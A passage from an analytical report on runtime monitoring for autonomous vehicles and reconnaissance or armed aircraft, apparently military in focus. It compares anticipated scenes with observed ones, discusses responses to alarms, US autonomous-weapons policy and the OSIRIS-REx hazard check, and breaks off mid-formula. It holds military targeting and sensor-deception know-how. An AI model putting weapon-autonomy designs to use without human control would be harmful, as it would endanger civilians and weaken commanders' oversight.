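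In this design, the system uses its picture to predict what each sensor's software should report, preferably as a list of objects. The software looks for the objects near their predicted positions and returns only the differences, or prediction errors. A small error leads to a small correction of the picture, while a large one counts as a "surprise", which could come from a sensor fault, a misreading, a flaw in the picture or an unexpected event.

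They compare the small corrections to a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement according to their accuracy. For a single quantity, the filter calculates

new estimate = prediction + K (measurement − prediction), with K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

where σₚ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the prediction and the measurement. In the earlier example, these were 2.4 and 1.8 pixels for the end of the bridge, so K is 0.64. If the bridge appears 3 pixels to the right of its predicted position, the filter moves the estimate by 1.9 pixels. If it appears 40 pixels to the right, 13 times the expected spread, the software should treat the difference as a surprise and leave the estimate alone until it has looked for a cause.

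A large prediction error can also reveal objects that the detector doesn't recognise. If an overturned truck blocks the road, the detector may fail to identify it, but the cars behind it suddenly disappear from view, which produces a large error.

### Proposed responses to a surprise

Jha and colleagues say a system can respond by adjusting its sensors, its picture or the world. "Adjusting the world" includes moving the vehicle. The choice depends on which sensors disagree with the prediction and for how long.

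| Pattern of prediction errors | Presumed cause | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, for a few frames | A glitch, such as a radar reflection | Ignore the sensor briefly and rely on the others |
| One sensor, for longer, with an outside cause | The sun dazzles the camera | Move into the shade of a nearby truck |
| A whole class of sensors | Fog hides the lane markings from the cameras | Infer the lanes from the movement of other cars on radar |
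| Several classes of sensors | The world has not developed as predicted | Correct the picture, or rebuild it from new sensor data |

A second, slower layer of software makes the choice, using general knowledge. Suppose a car on a motorway follows a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, the detector changes its label from "van" to "bicycle". If the slower layer has a rule that bicycles may not use motorways, it can keep the label "van". The same layer can add "ghosts" to the picture, which are low-probability objects in places the sensors can't see, such as a car behind a truck. If a real car then appears there, the system has already allowed for it.

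In the van example, the software makes the picture less cautious by discarding a possible cyclist. This contradicts Jha and colleagues' claim that everything this layer does makes the picture more cautious, although the claim is true of ghosts. Rules that lead the software to discard possible objects are riskier on a battlefield. For example, a rule that vehicles cannot ford the river in the valley would lead the software to dismiss a correct sighting of a vehicle that had forded it.

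### Faults that cause no surprise

Jha and colleagues make an exception for systematic faults. Suppose a car's perception software cannot detect red cars. Its picture will contain no red cars, it will predict none, and its sensors will report none. The prediction errors stay small until the car hits a red car. The same problem arises if the software places every object 10 feet too far to the left or always misreads a certain sign.

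Jha and colleagues want developers to find these faults before deployment. A simulator renders images of an artificial world, the perception software builds a picture from them, and the developers compare that picture with the artificial world. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles, some of them in rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance. This is far less than the RAND figures because a systematic fault affects many situations, while ordinary road testing also has to find very rare faults. But the simulation can only show that the software fails to recognise something if somebody included that thing. If it has no timber bridges, the developers won't discover that the software can't recognise them.

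Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, adds another safeguard. A separate computer builds a second picture with deliberately different software, and the two computers compare their pictures or periodically exchange them. If the computer that can't detect red cars receives a picture containing one, it will predict a red car, its sensors will report none, and the mismatch will reveal the fault. This works only if the second computer can detect red cars.

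The whole argument also assumes that other misreadings are independent, rare and localised, as Jha and colleagues say in slides from 2022. By then, they had some of the experimental validation they had called for. Bloomfield and Rushby remain cautious in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, offering prediction of this kind only as a possible way to build a trustworthy picture.

### When expectations change the observation

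Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues tested part of the idea on still images in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*. They trained software to judge whether an object fits its surroundings, then tested it on a collection of 106,060 images in which familiar objects, such as an elephant, appear in surprising places. The area under the curve was 0.980, so the monitor almost always ranked an out-of-place object as more surprising than an ordinary one. The simplest alternative, which used the network's own confidence, scored 0.043. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but reversing its ranking would have raised the score to 0.957.

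The accuracy of the labels may matter more for a scene comparison.

| Software | Correct labels, ordinary objects | Correct labels, out-of-place objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without the context network | 77% | 69% |
| With the context network | 98% | 30% |

Expectations helped the software recognise ordinary objects and made it much worse at recognising unexpected ones. Roy and colleagues regard the low score on unexpected objects as useful, since the monitor reports surprise in exactly the images where the labels are unreliable. But Jha and colleagues also want predictions to guide the sensors' software, and a detector given a prediction of a bridge may report one in a blurred image of a weir. The prediction then makes the observed scene more like the anticipated one before the two are compared. It would be safer to run the detector without the prediction, at least occasionally, and use that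 result for the check.

### Drifting pictures and stale maps

A running picture can also go wrong gradually. Suppose the aircraft watches the bridge for an hour in the late afternoon from 2 kilometres away, and its software mistakes the edge of the bridge's lengthening shadow for the edge of the bridge. The measured position moves by half a pixel each minute. Once a minute, the software moves the stored position a fifth of the way toward the new measurement. Leaving out random errors, the prediction error e changes by

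e ← 0.8e + 0.5

and levels off at 2.5 pixels. This is less than the expected spread of 3 pixels, so the error never counts as a surprise. After an hour, the stored position is 28 pixels, or 28 metres, from the true one. A cumulative sum test might detect that all the errors point the same way, but a test of single frames would not.

A prediction from fixed pre-mission data would have differed from the final measurement by 30 pixels, ten times the expected spread. Such data cannot drift because nothing in flight changes them. They can also reveal some systematic faults. For example, if the detector misses timber bridges and the map contains one, the two scenes disagree. Pre-mission data do not help with trucks and other things that no map contains.

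However, fixed data go stale. In the earlier example, a bridge had a 14 percent chance of being gone after 30 days. Once it is gone, every flight raises the same alarm until somebody corrects the map, whereas a system that uses a running picture can record the loss and then predict a river with no bridge. A system also can't use fixed data to predict where a moving truck will be in the next second.

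A system could use both. It would predict from the running picture, keep an unaltered copy of the pre-mission data, and regularly compare the two. In the shadow example, this comparison would show that the bridge had apparently moved 28 metres in an hour, which is unlikely to be real.

### Predicting the next video frame

Some early monitors used recent video as their running picture. In *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017) detected abnormal events in video by predicting the next frame and comparing it with the real one, which they believed no one had done before. Most methods at the time trained a network to reconstruct normal frames and flagged any frames it reconstructed badly, but the network would not necessarily reconstruct abnormal frames worse than normal ones.

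*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) applies frame prediction to a ground vehicle. Its network takes the last four camera frames and the steering commands, and predicts the next frame for each of 15 possible commands. The software finds the predicted frame that most resembles the real one and compares that frame's command with the one the vehicle received. If the vehicle received a command to go straight but the real frame looks like the prediction for a left turn, the steering may have failed or the wheels may have slipped.

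Successive frames look so similar that a network can score well by copying the last one. Its predictions would then look much the same for every command, so a match with the observed scene would be almost useless. Patel and colleagues therefore rewarded the network during training for similarity to the real next frame and penalised it, at half the weight, for similarity to the previous frame. Suppose the two frames have a similarity of 0.9 (1 means identical). On these two terms, copying earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, and a perfect prediction earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Without the penalty, the scores would be 0.9 and 1.0, so the penalty widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.15.

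To simulate faults, a human driver overrode the vehicle's controller in a corridor and steered it into a wall, once by turning right too late and once by turning left too early. Patel and colleagues then gave the monitor the camera images from these drives and the controller's correct commands. They show example plots in which the monitor flags the mismatch, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates. Even a reliable version would mainly test whether the vehicle follows its commands. Because the monitor's predictions start from the last few frames, it cannot detect a bridge that is missing from all of them.

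Researchers soon tested other predictors on road traffic. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) evaluated two networks that predict whole frames, including the one that Patel and colleagues had built on. *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (2019) instead predicted where cars, bicycles and pedestrians would appear and how the car carrying the camera would move, because whole frames are extremely hard to predict when the camera moves fast. It outperformed the best published method at the time. An aircraft's camera also moves fast, which is another reason to predict objects.

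### Deception

Accidental errors often produce a mismatch because they arise independently of the check, but an opponent can choose errors that don't. If the planners expect an empty field and the opponent wants it to look empty, successful concealment produces a match. A match is therefore the weakest evidence in the places where the opponent gains most from deception. Thresholds set from calibration flights, including conformal thresholds, do not protect against this, because the opponent was not trying to deceive anyone on those flights.

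Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, explain why deception also makes testing difficult. They worked on RAID, a program that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2004 to 2008. Its software estimated the hidden positions of enemy fighters in a city. The error in these estimates depends on the deceiver's skill as well as the software, so a system that passes its tests against one opponent may fail against another. They consider detailed maps relatively immune to manipulation, unlike reports of enemy positions. The valley's terrain is therefore a more trustworthy reference than yesterday's report that the field was empty.

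Because of this dependence on the opponent, Kott and Milks compared the software with human experts. In simulated battles, retired officers commanded the enemy and could use any tactics they liked. The opposing commander started with information on about a quarter or less of the enemy force, with help from either four staff officers or the software. To score an estimate, Kott and Milks drew circles around the estimated positions and enlarged them until they contained half of the actual ones. For the best 60 percent of estimates, a radius of 76 metres was enough for the software and 115 metres for the staff.

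The software clearly did better than the staff, but the comparison measures only relative performance. A deception that fools both equally won't show up in it.

Armed forces still want better countermeasures. The UK Defence and Security Accelerator's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) is a funding call for systems that detect and counter attempts to deceive surveillance. It describes current methods of managing sensors and combining their data as "largely built for benign environments" and unfit for this problem. An earlier phase paid for algorithms and simulated demonstrations. Phase 2 offers up to £1 million, probably for one or two projects, and requires a demonstration with a realistic sensor network by the end of 2027. The call suggests that the Ministry of Defence didn't yet have what it wanted.

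### What a second check adds

The usual defence against shared errors is to add an independent sensor or source. Suppose a camera check and a radar check each miss 10 percent of the errors in the picture. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the errors. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 percent, because the second check catches no errors that the first missed.

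Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a share s of all errors defeats every check, and each check independently misses a fraction q of the rest. Each check still misses 10 percent overall if s + (1 − s)q = 0.10. Two checks together then miss

s + (1 − s)q²

and three miss s + (1 − s)q³.

| Errors that defeat every check | Missed by one check | Missed by two | Missed by three |
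|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half of each check's misses have a common cause, a second check catches only about half of the errors the first one missed, and a third catches almost none of the rest. Looking for the common cause then makes more sense than buying another sensor.

Roy and colleagues consider it plausible that sensors fail independently if they measure different physical phenomena and their data is interpreted by completely different software, trained on different data. For example, the sun can dazzle a camera without affecting a radar. But Jha and colleagues see no reason to expect independent failures from several networks that process the same images. Different sensors can also fail together if they depend on the same equipment or data. In the earlier example of a map that was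 1.6 metres too far east, the aircraft had used that same map to find its position. A camera check and a radar check would both miss the error because both would start from the same wrong position.

Engineers can test for dependence by planting known errors in the picture and counting how many both checks miss. With 100 planted errors, they should expect about one joint miss if the checks are independent, and about five if half the misses have a common cause. A test of this size can reveal strong dependence, but telling a joint miss rate of 1.0 percent from 1.8 percent would take more than a thousand planted errors. Engineers can also miss kinds of errors they didn't think to plant, and an opponent who discovers what the two checks have in common will concentrate on errors that both miss.

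## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm means the aircraft may no longer be able to determine whether it is inside its planned envelope, the limits that commanders approved before the flight. What it should do next depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, how much time remains, and what would be lost by stopping.

### Turning the envelope into tests

Software can't test an instruction such as "stay in the valley and observe". Engineers have to rewrite it as limits that a computer can check several times a second.

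| Limit | Test during the flight | What the test relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The estimated position is inside a polygon on the map | The navigation system |
| Height | The aircraft is 200 to 600 metres above the ground | The radar altimeter |
| Time | It is earlier than 18:00 | The clock |
| Conditions | Visibility is at least 5 kilometres | An estimate of haze from the camera |
| Fuel | There is enough to get home, plus 20 minutes | The fuel gauge and the estimated distance home |
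| Actions | The command is on the approved list | The software that carries out commands |

The area test can pass even when the aircraft is outside the area. Suppose jamming has shifted the position estimate by 400 metres. The aircraft is 100 metres beyond the boundary, but its computer places it 300 metres inside and reports no violation.

A safety margin helps if the system knows how uncertain its position is. The test then becomes

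d > kσ

where d is the estimated distance to the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the position error, and k is usually 2 or 3. If the system believes that σ is 50 metres and k is 3, it requires 150 metres, and the aircraft still passes with 300. If it knew that jamming had raised σ to 200 metres, it would require 600 metres and turn back. A scene comparison can supply this missing knowledge, because a sideways error of 400 metres shifts a bridge 2 kilometres away by 400 pixels.

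A time limit works even when the aircraft doesn't know where it is, because the clock doesn't depend on the system's picture of the battlefield. But it only loosely limits how far the aircraft can fly, since at 60 metres per second it can cover 144 kilometres in 40 minutes.

### Eight responses, from mild to severe

| Response | Time | Fuel | Communications | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
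| Look again | A second for another frame, a minute for another pass | None, or about 4 kilometres of flight | None | The same fault may recur |
| Use another sensor | Seconds | Little | None | Both sensors may depend on the same wrong position |
| Widen the uncertainty | None | None | None | Later errors look less unusual |
| Drop the suspect data | None | None | None | The data may have been right |
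| Restrict actions | None | Little | None | The mission achieves less |
| Ask a person | Half a minute or more | Whatever the aircraft burns while it waits | A working two-way link | Jamming or terrain may block the link |
| Hold | Until fuel runs low | 3.6 kilometres of range per minute | None | A circling aircraft is an easy target |
| Return or abort | The flight home | The reserve | None | The route home may rely on the same wrong picture |

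Widening the uncertainty can stop the alarm before anyone has found its cause. If the system raises the expected spread of the bridge's position from 3 to 10 pixels, a difference of 15 pixels falls from five standard deviations to one and a half, and the alarm stops. It would be safer to keep the alarm on until its cause is found, and to apply the wider uncertainty to the area test as well, so that the aircraft stays further from the boundary.

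Dropping data is a stronger step, because the system has to decide which source is wrong. If it stops using the camera when the map is wrong, it loses the only source that contradicts the map. Restricting actions doesn't require the system to identify the faulty source. The aircraft might keep taking photographs but stop reporting the bridge as usable, and an armed aircraft might lock its weapons. Costello and Xu applied the same logic when they set a stricter error limit for the irreversible withdrawal.

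An operator may not be able to answer before the aircraft has to turn. If the bridge is 2 kilometres ahead, the aircraft reaches it in 33 seconds. At a bank angle of 30 degrees its turning radius is about 640 metres, so it has to start turning within 23 seconds to turn back before the bridge. Sending a 1-megabyte photograph over a link of 200 kilobits per second takes 40 seconds. A 50-kilobyte crop of the bridge takes only 2 seconds, but if the operator needs 30 seconds to study it, the answer still comes too late. The aircraft would have to turn away first and query the operator while it circles.

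Planners also have to decide what the aircraft does if nobody answers the alarm. If it continues by default, an opponent can jam the link to keep operators from stopping the mission, but aborting by default would let the opponent end any mission by jamming it. The better default depends on what the aircraft was about to do, and for a weapon release it should surely be to refrain.

### When stopping is dangerous

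A car can often stop safely, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Its holding circle is about 1.3 kilometres wide, so in a narrower valley a full turn would take it into the slope. Climbing above the ridge avoids the slope but may expose the aircraft to the air-defence battery on the other side. A ground vehicle that halts on the only road may block the convoy behind it. An underwater vehicle can surface to get a satellite position, but doing so may reveal it.

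Returning is riskiest when the alarm concerns the aircraft's own position. If the navigation system is off by 400 metres, the route home may be too, and it may pass through a gap in the hills less than 400 metres wide. The aircraft might do better to climb on a compass heading, which needs neither the map nor a satellite signal. For some missions, engineers can plan a safe retreat in advance, as they did for the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, which was programmed to back away from an asteroid if it predicted an unsafe touchdown.

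### Choosing between continuing and aborting

Let p be the probability that the picture is wrong, L the loss from continuing with a wrong picture, and A the cost of aborting, including any danger on the way home. If continuing with a correct picture costs nothing, the aircraft should abort when

pL > A, or p > A / L

This is the earlier rule for alarm thresholds, with A as the penalty for a false alarm and L − A as the penalty for a miss.

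Suppose the aircraft is guiding a supply convoy to the bridge, which appears 15 pixels out of place. In the earlier example, that offset left a 44 percent probability that the system's picture was wrong, either because the bridge was new or because the map entry was bad. If the picture is wrong, the bridge may not bear the trucks, and the convoy loses an average of 9 hours. Aborting sends the convoy along another road, which takes 3 hours longer.

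- Continuing costs 0.44 × 9 ≈ 4.0 hours on average.
- Aborting costs 3 hours.

Of these two options, aborting is better. But the infrared camera offers a third. There is about a 41 percent chance that it finds the bridge in the same displaced position. The probability of a wrong picture then rises to 96 percent, and the convoy takes the other road. Otherwise the probability falls to about 7.5 percent, and continuing costs only 0.7 hours. On average, looking first costs

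0.41 × 3 + 0.59 × 0.7 ≈ 1.6 hours

which is 1.4 hours less than aborting at once. A minute spent on a second look is clearly worthwhile, unless the aircraft would have to spend it within range of the battery.

The result is sensitive to the guessed values. Doubling the prior probability of a camera or software error, as in the earlier example, lowers the probability of a wrong picture to about 28 percent. The expected loss from continuing is then 2.6 hours, which is less than the loss from aborting immediately. If the other road is exposed to ambush, so that taking it is equivalent to losing 5 hours, continuing is better even when the probability of a wrong picture is 44 percent. Hours are a poor measure if the bridge might collapse under a truck. Commanders would have to give L a much higher value, and a small probability of error would then justify aborting.

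### Runtime assurance

The software that plans a route may be too complex to verify. Runtime assurance surrounds it with a monitor, a backup controller and a switch, which are simple enough to verify. The planner flies the aircraft as long as the monitor finds that the backup could still keep the aircraft safe. The switch hands control to the backup just before that stops being true.

The timing matters most. Suppose a ridge ahead rises 300 metres above the aircraft, and the backup can only fly straight and climb at 10 metres per second. The climb takes 30 seconds, and the switch needs another second. With a margin of three standard deviations for the position error, the monitor has to act when the ridge is still at a distance of

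60 × (30 + 1) + 3σ

or 2,010 metres if σ is 50 metres. If jamming raises σ to 400 metres, the distance becomes 3,060 metres. A monitor that still assumes 50 metres could switch more than a kilometre too late.

Runtime assurance protects against a bad planner but not necessarily against errors in the system's picture, because the monitor and the backup may use the same position estimate as the planner. If they do, all three can fail together. The monitor could increase σ after a scene alarm. The backup should also rely on as little of the picture as possible, for example by using only a compass, a barometer and a radar altimeter. Designers usually add a delay before the planner regains control, so that the planner and the backup don't alternate every few seconds.

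The switch is a yes-or-no decision, and a monitor can make it better if it knows how dangerous the situation is. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, estimate that danger continuously. Their method starts with a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw before the mission. On the left are threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. In the middle is the moment when control is lost, such as approaching an obstacle too fast. On the right is the consequence, a collision. Between them are barriers that may stop the sequence. With one threat and two barriers, the collision rate is

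R = R₀ (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

where R₀ is the rate of the threat and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the barriers work under current conditions.

Hartsell and colleagues' simulated car has two barriers against collisions, first a neural network that drives using camera images and then radar-based emergency braking. They used simulations to estimate how faults and weather affect each barrier. The braking system worked about 83 percent of the time in the lightest rain and around 5 percent in the heaviest. If a car meets one obstacle a minute and the network avoids 60 percent of obstacles, the collision rate R is about 0.07 per minute in the lightest rain and 0.38 in the heaviest. The probability of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−Rt), which over one minute is 7 percent in the lightest rain and 32 percent in the heaviest.

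The estimates were tested in 608 simulated runs over 46 scenes, with rain, glare and blurred or partly covered cameras. The estimated and observed collision rates rose together, but high estimates were too high. On the line fitted to all the runs, an estimate of 3 collisions per minute corresponded to an observed rate of about 1.8.

Hartsell and colleagues also compared their changing estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average they observed. They report a "likelihood ratio of 30.9" in favour of the changing estimate, but this number is a difference between logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio is about 26 trillion. That ratio accumulates over 608 runs, and in a typical run the changing estimate gave the outcome a probability only about 5 percent higher than the fixed rate did. The result is strong evidence that the estimates contain information,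 but it does little to show that they can predict a particular collision.

The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it raised the time for each driving decision from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds. The valley aircraft would fly about 12 metres in the extra time.

In a second, preliminary example, a simulated underwater vehicle was following a pipeline when one of its thrusters weakened, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle responded by redistributing the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. For the car, Hartsell and colleagues tested whether the estimates matched the collisions but left using them to switch controllers for future work. The method assumes that the system knows the weather exactly and that barriers share no hidden cause of failure. A residual from a scene comparison could serve as one more monitor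 output, but someone would first have to measure how often each barrier fails at each size of residual.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car design with escalating responses. If several perception models disagree, the car ignores the one that differs from the rest. If the scene is unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler program that groups laser points and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If that isn't enough, it stops. A remote operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car or send somebody to it. The car takes back control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

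Two monitors trigger these responses. The first compares the object lists from the different models, but only inside a zone that the car calculates from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This limits alarms about distant objects that don't matter yet. The second is an out-of-distribution detector, and neither monitor compares the view with a map.

The researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and laser scanners and staged two scenes in a car park at Clausthal, Germany. In one, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model labelled it a truck, and the laser model detected no vehicle. When the box came within the safety zone, the monitor raised an alarm and triggered an emergency stop.

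In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The out-of-distribution detector flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the data. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car. This is an improvement only if the driving software avoids the person, which the researchers didn't examine in this trial.

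Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative. They tested each monitor separately and give no detection or false-alarm rates. They had not yet tested the switch to the simpler program, which is the most distinctive part of the design. The first monitor could not use a majority vote because it had only two models, and when two models disagree, there is no majority to indicate which one is wrong. The trial is evidence that an alarm can stop a real car in a staged scene. Aslam and colleagues plan quantitative tests on public roads.

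### What US policy requires of a weapon

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It wouldn't cover an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, but it would apply if the aircraft in the valley carried such weapons. Under the 2023 text, a weapon has to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues, so aborting and asking a person are the only two of the eight responses above that would be allowed in that case.

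This version may no longer be in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. In late July, Noah Tan (2026) was still calling for updated definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

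Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of hurriedly revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. He asked how the department would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons have geographic limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an adversary.

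Critics consider even the 2023 version too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that senior officials can waive the required high-level review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed that review.

The requirement to stop or ask also works only if the weapon can detect that it has left its limits. In the earlier example, the aircraft was 100 metres outside its area, but its computer had not detected this. Comparing the anticipated and observed scenes could reveal the error.

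### Does a scene check support human control?

Commanders approve an attack believing, for example, that the battery is in the field, the barn is empty, and the road is clear. If the attack comes an hour later, some of those beliefs may be out of date. A scene check can stop the weapon if the place no longer matches what the commander approved, and it can give an operator a specific reason to intervene. Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said people will need to be confident that AI picking targets will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

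Sceptics can reply that an alarm supports control only if the operator has the time, information and authority to act on it. The valley operator had 23 seconds to act. Most alarms may also be false when real errors are rare. Designers can partly address these problems by making the weapon hold fire automatically after an alarm, which gives the operator more time to decide whether to resume.

A matching scene also doesn't make an attack lawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The battery may be where the map shows it while a family shelters in the barn beside it, or while its crew is trying to surrender. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a US investigation into a strike that hit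 an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The article doesn't give the cause, but a building's outline can match the pre-mission data whether the building is a barracks or a school.

Supporters of scene checks can accept this and still defend them, because a mismatch can be a good reason to stop even if a match never justifies firing. Planners can also add legally relevant facts to the anticipated scene, such as "no people near the barn". Software can test some of these facts, though a camera can't see through the barn's roof. Proportionality is harder to test because it depends on how much the target matters at that moment, which no sensor measures.

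Whether the distinction between stopping and firing holds in practice depends on who starts the attack. If a person has to approve each attack, a match between the anticipated and observed scenes is only one piece of evidence. Bloomberg News reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But under such an arrangement, an attack could go ahead unless the person monitoring it objects, and an operator who gets no alarm may have no reason to object. A match would then in effect permit the attack, even if nobody had designed the system that way.

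## Where such checks have been used

A vehicle can use the difference between the anticipated and observed scenes to correct its position, but only by assuming that its map is right. To test the map, it needs another way of knowing where it is. Most systems on the public record only correct a position. If the bridge in the valley had moved, such a system might ignore the bridge or adjust its position to fit, but it wouldn't report that the bridge had moved.

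The fullest public record of a check that could also stop a mission comes from OSIRIS-REx, a NASA spacecraft that collected material from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. It touched the surface with a sampling head on the end of an arm, released nitrogen gas to stir up the ground, and backed away after a few seconds.

### A wrong picture of Bennu

The mission's largest known error was in its pre-mission data. Astronomers on Earth had estimated Bennu's shape from radar and measured how quickly its surface warmed and cooled. According to *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025), the team expected large areas like beaches, because places on Earth with similar thermal behaviour are covered in fine material. Engineers designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. When it arrived in late 2018, its cameras showed boulders almost everywhere.

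Radar had given Bennu's shape very accurately, but the inference about its surface was wrong. In *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues put the radius of the largest hazard-free sites at no more than 8 metres, and Burns and Lauretta later put it at 4 metres. Even an 8-metre radius gives only about a tenth of the area the engineers had planned for.

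People, rather than an automatic check, found this error by surveying the asteroid from a safe distance, which left them almost two years to respond before the spacecraft touched the surface. They improved their models of the spacecraft's motion, reducing the expected position error at contact from 17–20 metres to about 8 metres (three standard deviations) at the chosen site, Nightingale. The spacecraft could still miss the small safe area, so the team added software that would let it back away if it was about to touch the wrong spot.

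### Matching rendered features to camera images

The team originally planned to navigate by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar would have measured the distance to the surface accurately but sideways position less accurately, and large boulders along the approach made its altitude readings hard to predict. Problems with the lidar hardware had already led engineers to develop a camera-based backup called Natural Feature Tracking (NFT). After seeing the boulders, the team made NFT the primary system.

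NFT stored a catalogue of terrain models, each covering a patch of Bennu's surface. The team built them from photographs taken earlier in the mission, combining stereo views with shading to work out slopes. During the descent, the computer rendered each feature as it should appear from the spacecraft's estimated position, then correlated the rendering with the camera image to measure how far the feature was from its predicted place. A Kalman filter used these offsets to update the estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity, as Lorenz and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from OSIRIS-Rex Autonomous Navigation Using Natural Feature Tracking*.

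The terrain models recorded brightness as well as shape. Tests in *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) showed that shape alone wasn't enough for NFT, and that noisy or widely spaced laser measurements also led to poor correlation.

NFT also rejected matches below a minimum correlation score to protect the position estimate from poor matches. If a boulder's shadow spoiled one match, the computer could rely on other features. But rejecting a match doesn't identify the cause of the low score.

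Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* that every feature scored well above the minimum during the actual descent. The residuals also stayed small, which the team takes as evidence that the features were in the right places relative to one another. Small residuals couldn't rule out an error shared by all the features, such as a whole catalogue half a metre too far east.

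Such an error would be harmless if the hazard map had the same shift, because the spacecraft would still know where it was relative to the boulders. It could be dangerous if the hazards and landmarks came from separate surveys that didn't line up. This mattered for OSIRIS-REx, which used models built from photographs to find its position and a more detailed model built from scanning lidar to predict where it would touch the surface. *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) reports that the models underwent a series of validation tests before the descent.

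### How the spacecraft decided whether to back away

The spacecraft made several comparisons during its descent. The times below come from NASA's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), and the heights of the two burns come from Berry and colleagues.

| Time before contact | Height above the site | What the computer worked out | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 3 hours | Falling from orbit | Position, by matching images to the catalogue | Correct its position and velocity |
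| 23 minutes | Just above 125 metres | Its position and speed at the next burn | Adjust the next two burns |
| 9 minutes | Below 50 metres | The expected contact point | Keep updating the prediction |
| About 1 minute | 5 metres | The chance of touching a hazard | Continue or back away |

An earlier version of the software could order the spacecraft to back away only if the predicted contact point was too far from the centre of the site. Berry and colleagues describe this check as protection against an event that sent the spacecraft far off course. On a small, rocky site, however, a contact point close to the centre could still be unsafe. NASASpaceflight's *TAG, you're it; OSIRIS-REx collects sample at asteroid Bennu* (2020) distinguishes an abort for flying off course from one for drifting toward a hazard.

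The team therefore made a hazard map. The spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees during contact, so a boulder could be dangerous even if the sampling head missed it. At a height of 5 metres, the computer compared the map with the predicted contact point and its uncertainty:

P(unsafe) = ∫∫ p(x, y) dx dy, taken over the hazardous areas

where p(x, y) is the probability density of contact at each point. If the result was above a set threshold, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave.

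Before the descent, Berry and colleagues used 1.27 metres as a conservative three-standard-deviation error for the final prediction of the contact point. If this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42 metres in each direction, a spacecraft predicted to touch 1 metre outside the straight edge of a hazardous area has about a 0.9 percent chance of touching inside it. At half a metre, the chance is about 12 percent. Because of this uncertainty, the spacecraft could back away from a point that was actually safe.

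On the team's maps, red areas were potential hazards and green areas were safe to touch. Yellow areas were safe ground close enough to a hazard to cause an abort, a false alarm that the team accepted in advance. Pink areas contained hazards too small to trigger an abort, which made them missed detections.

Berry and colleagues set the threshold for each site so that the total probability of unsafe contact would be 0.5 percent, which left a margin below the required limit of 1 percent. They then calculated the chance of success as

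P(success) = 1 − P(back away) − P(unsafe)

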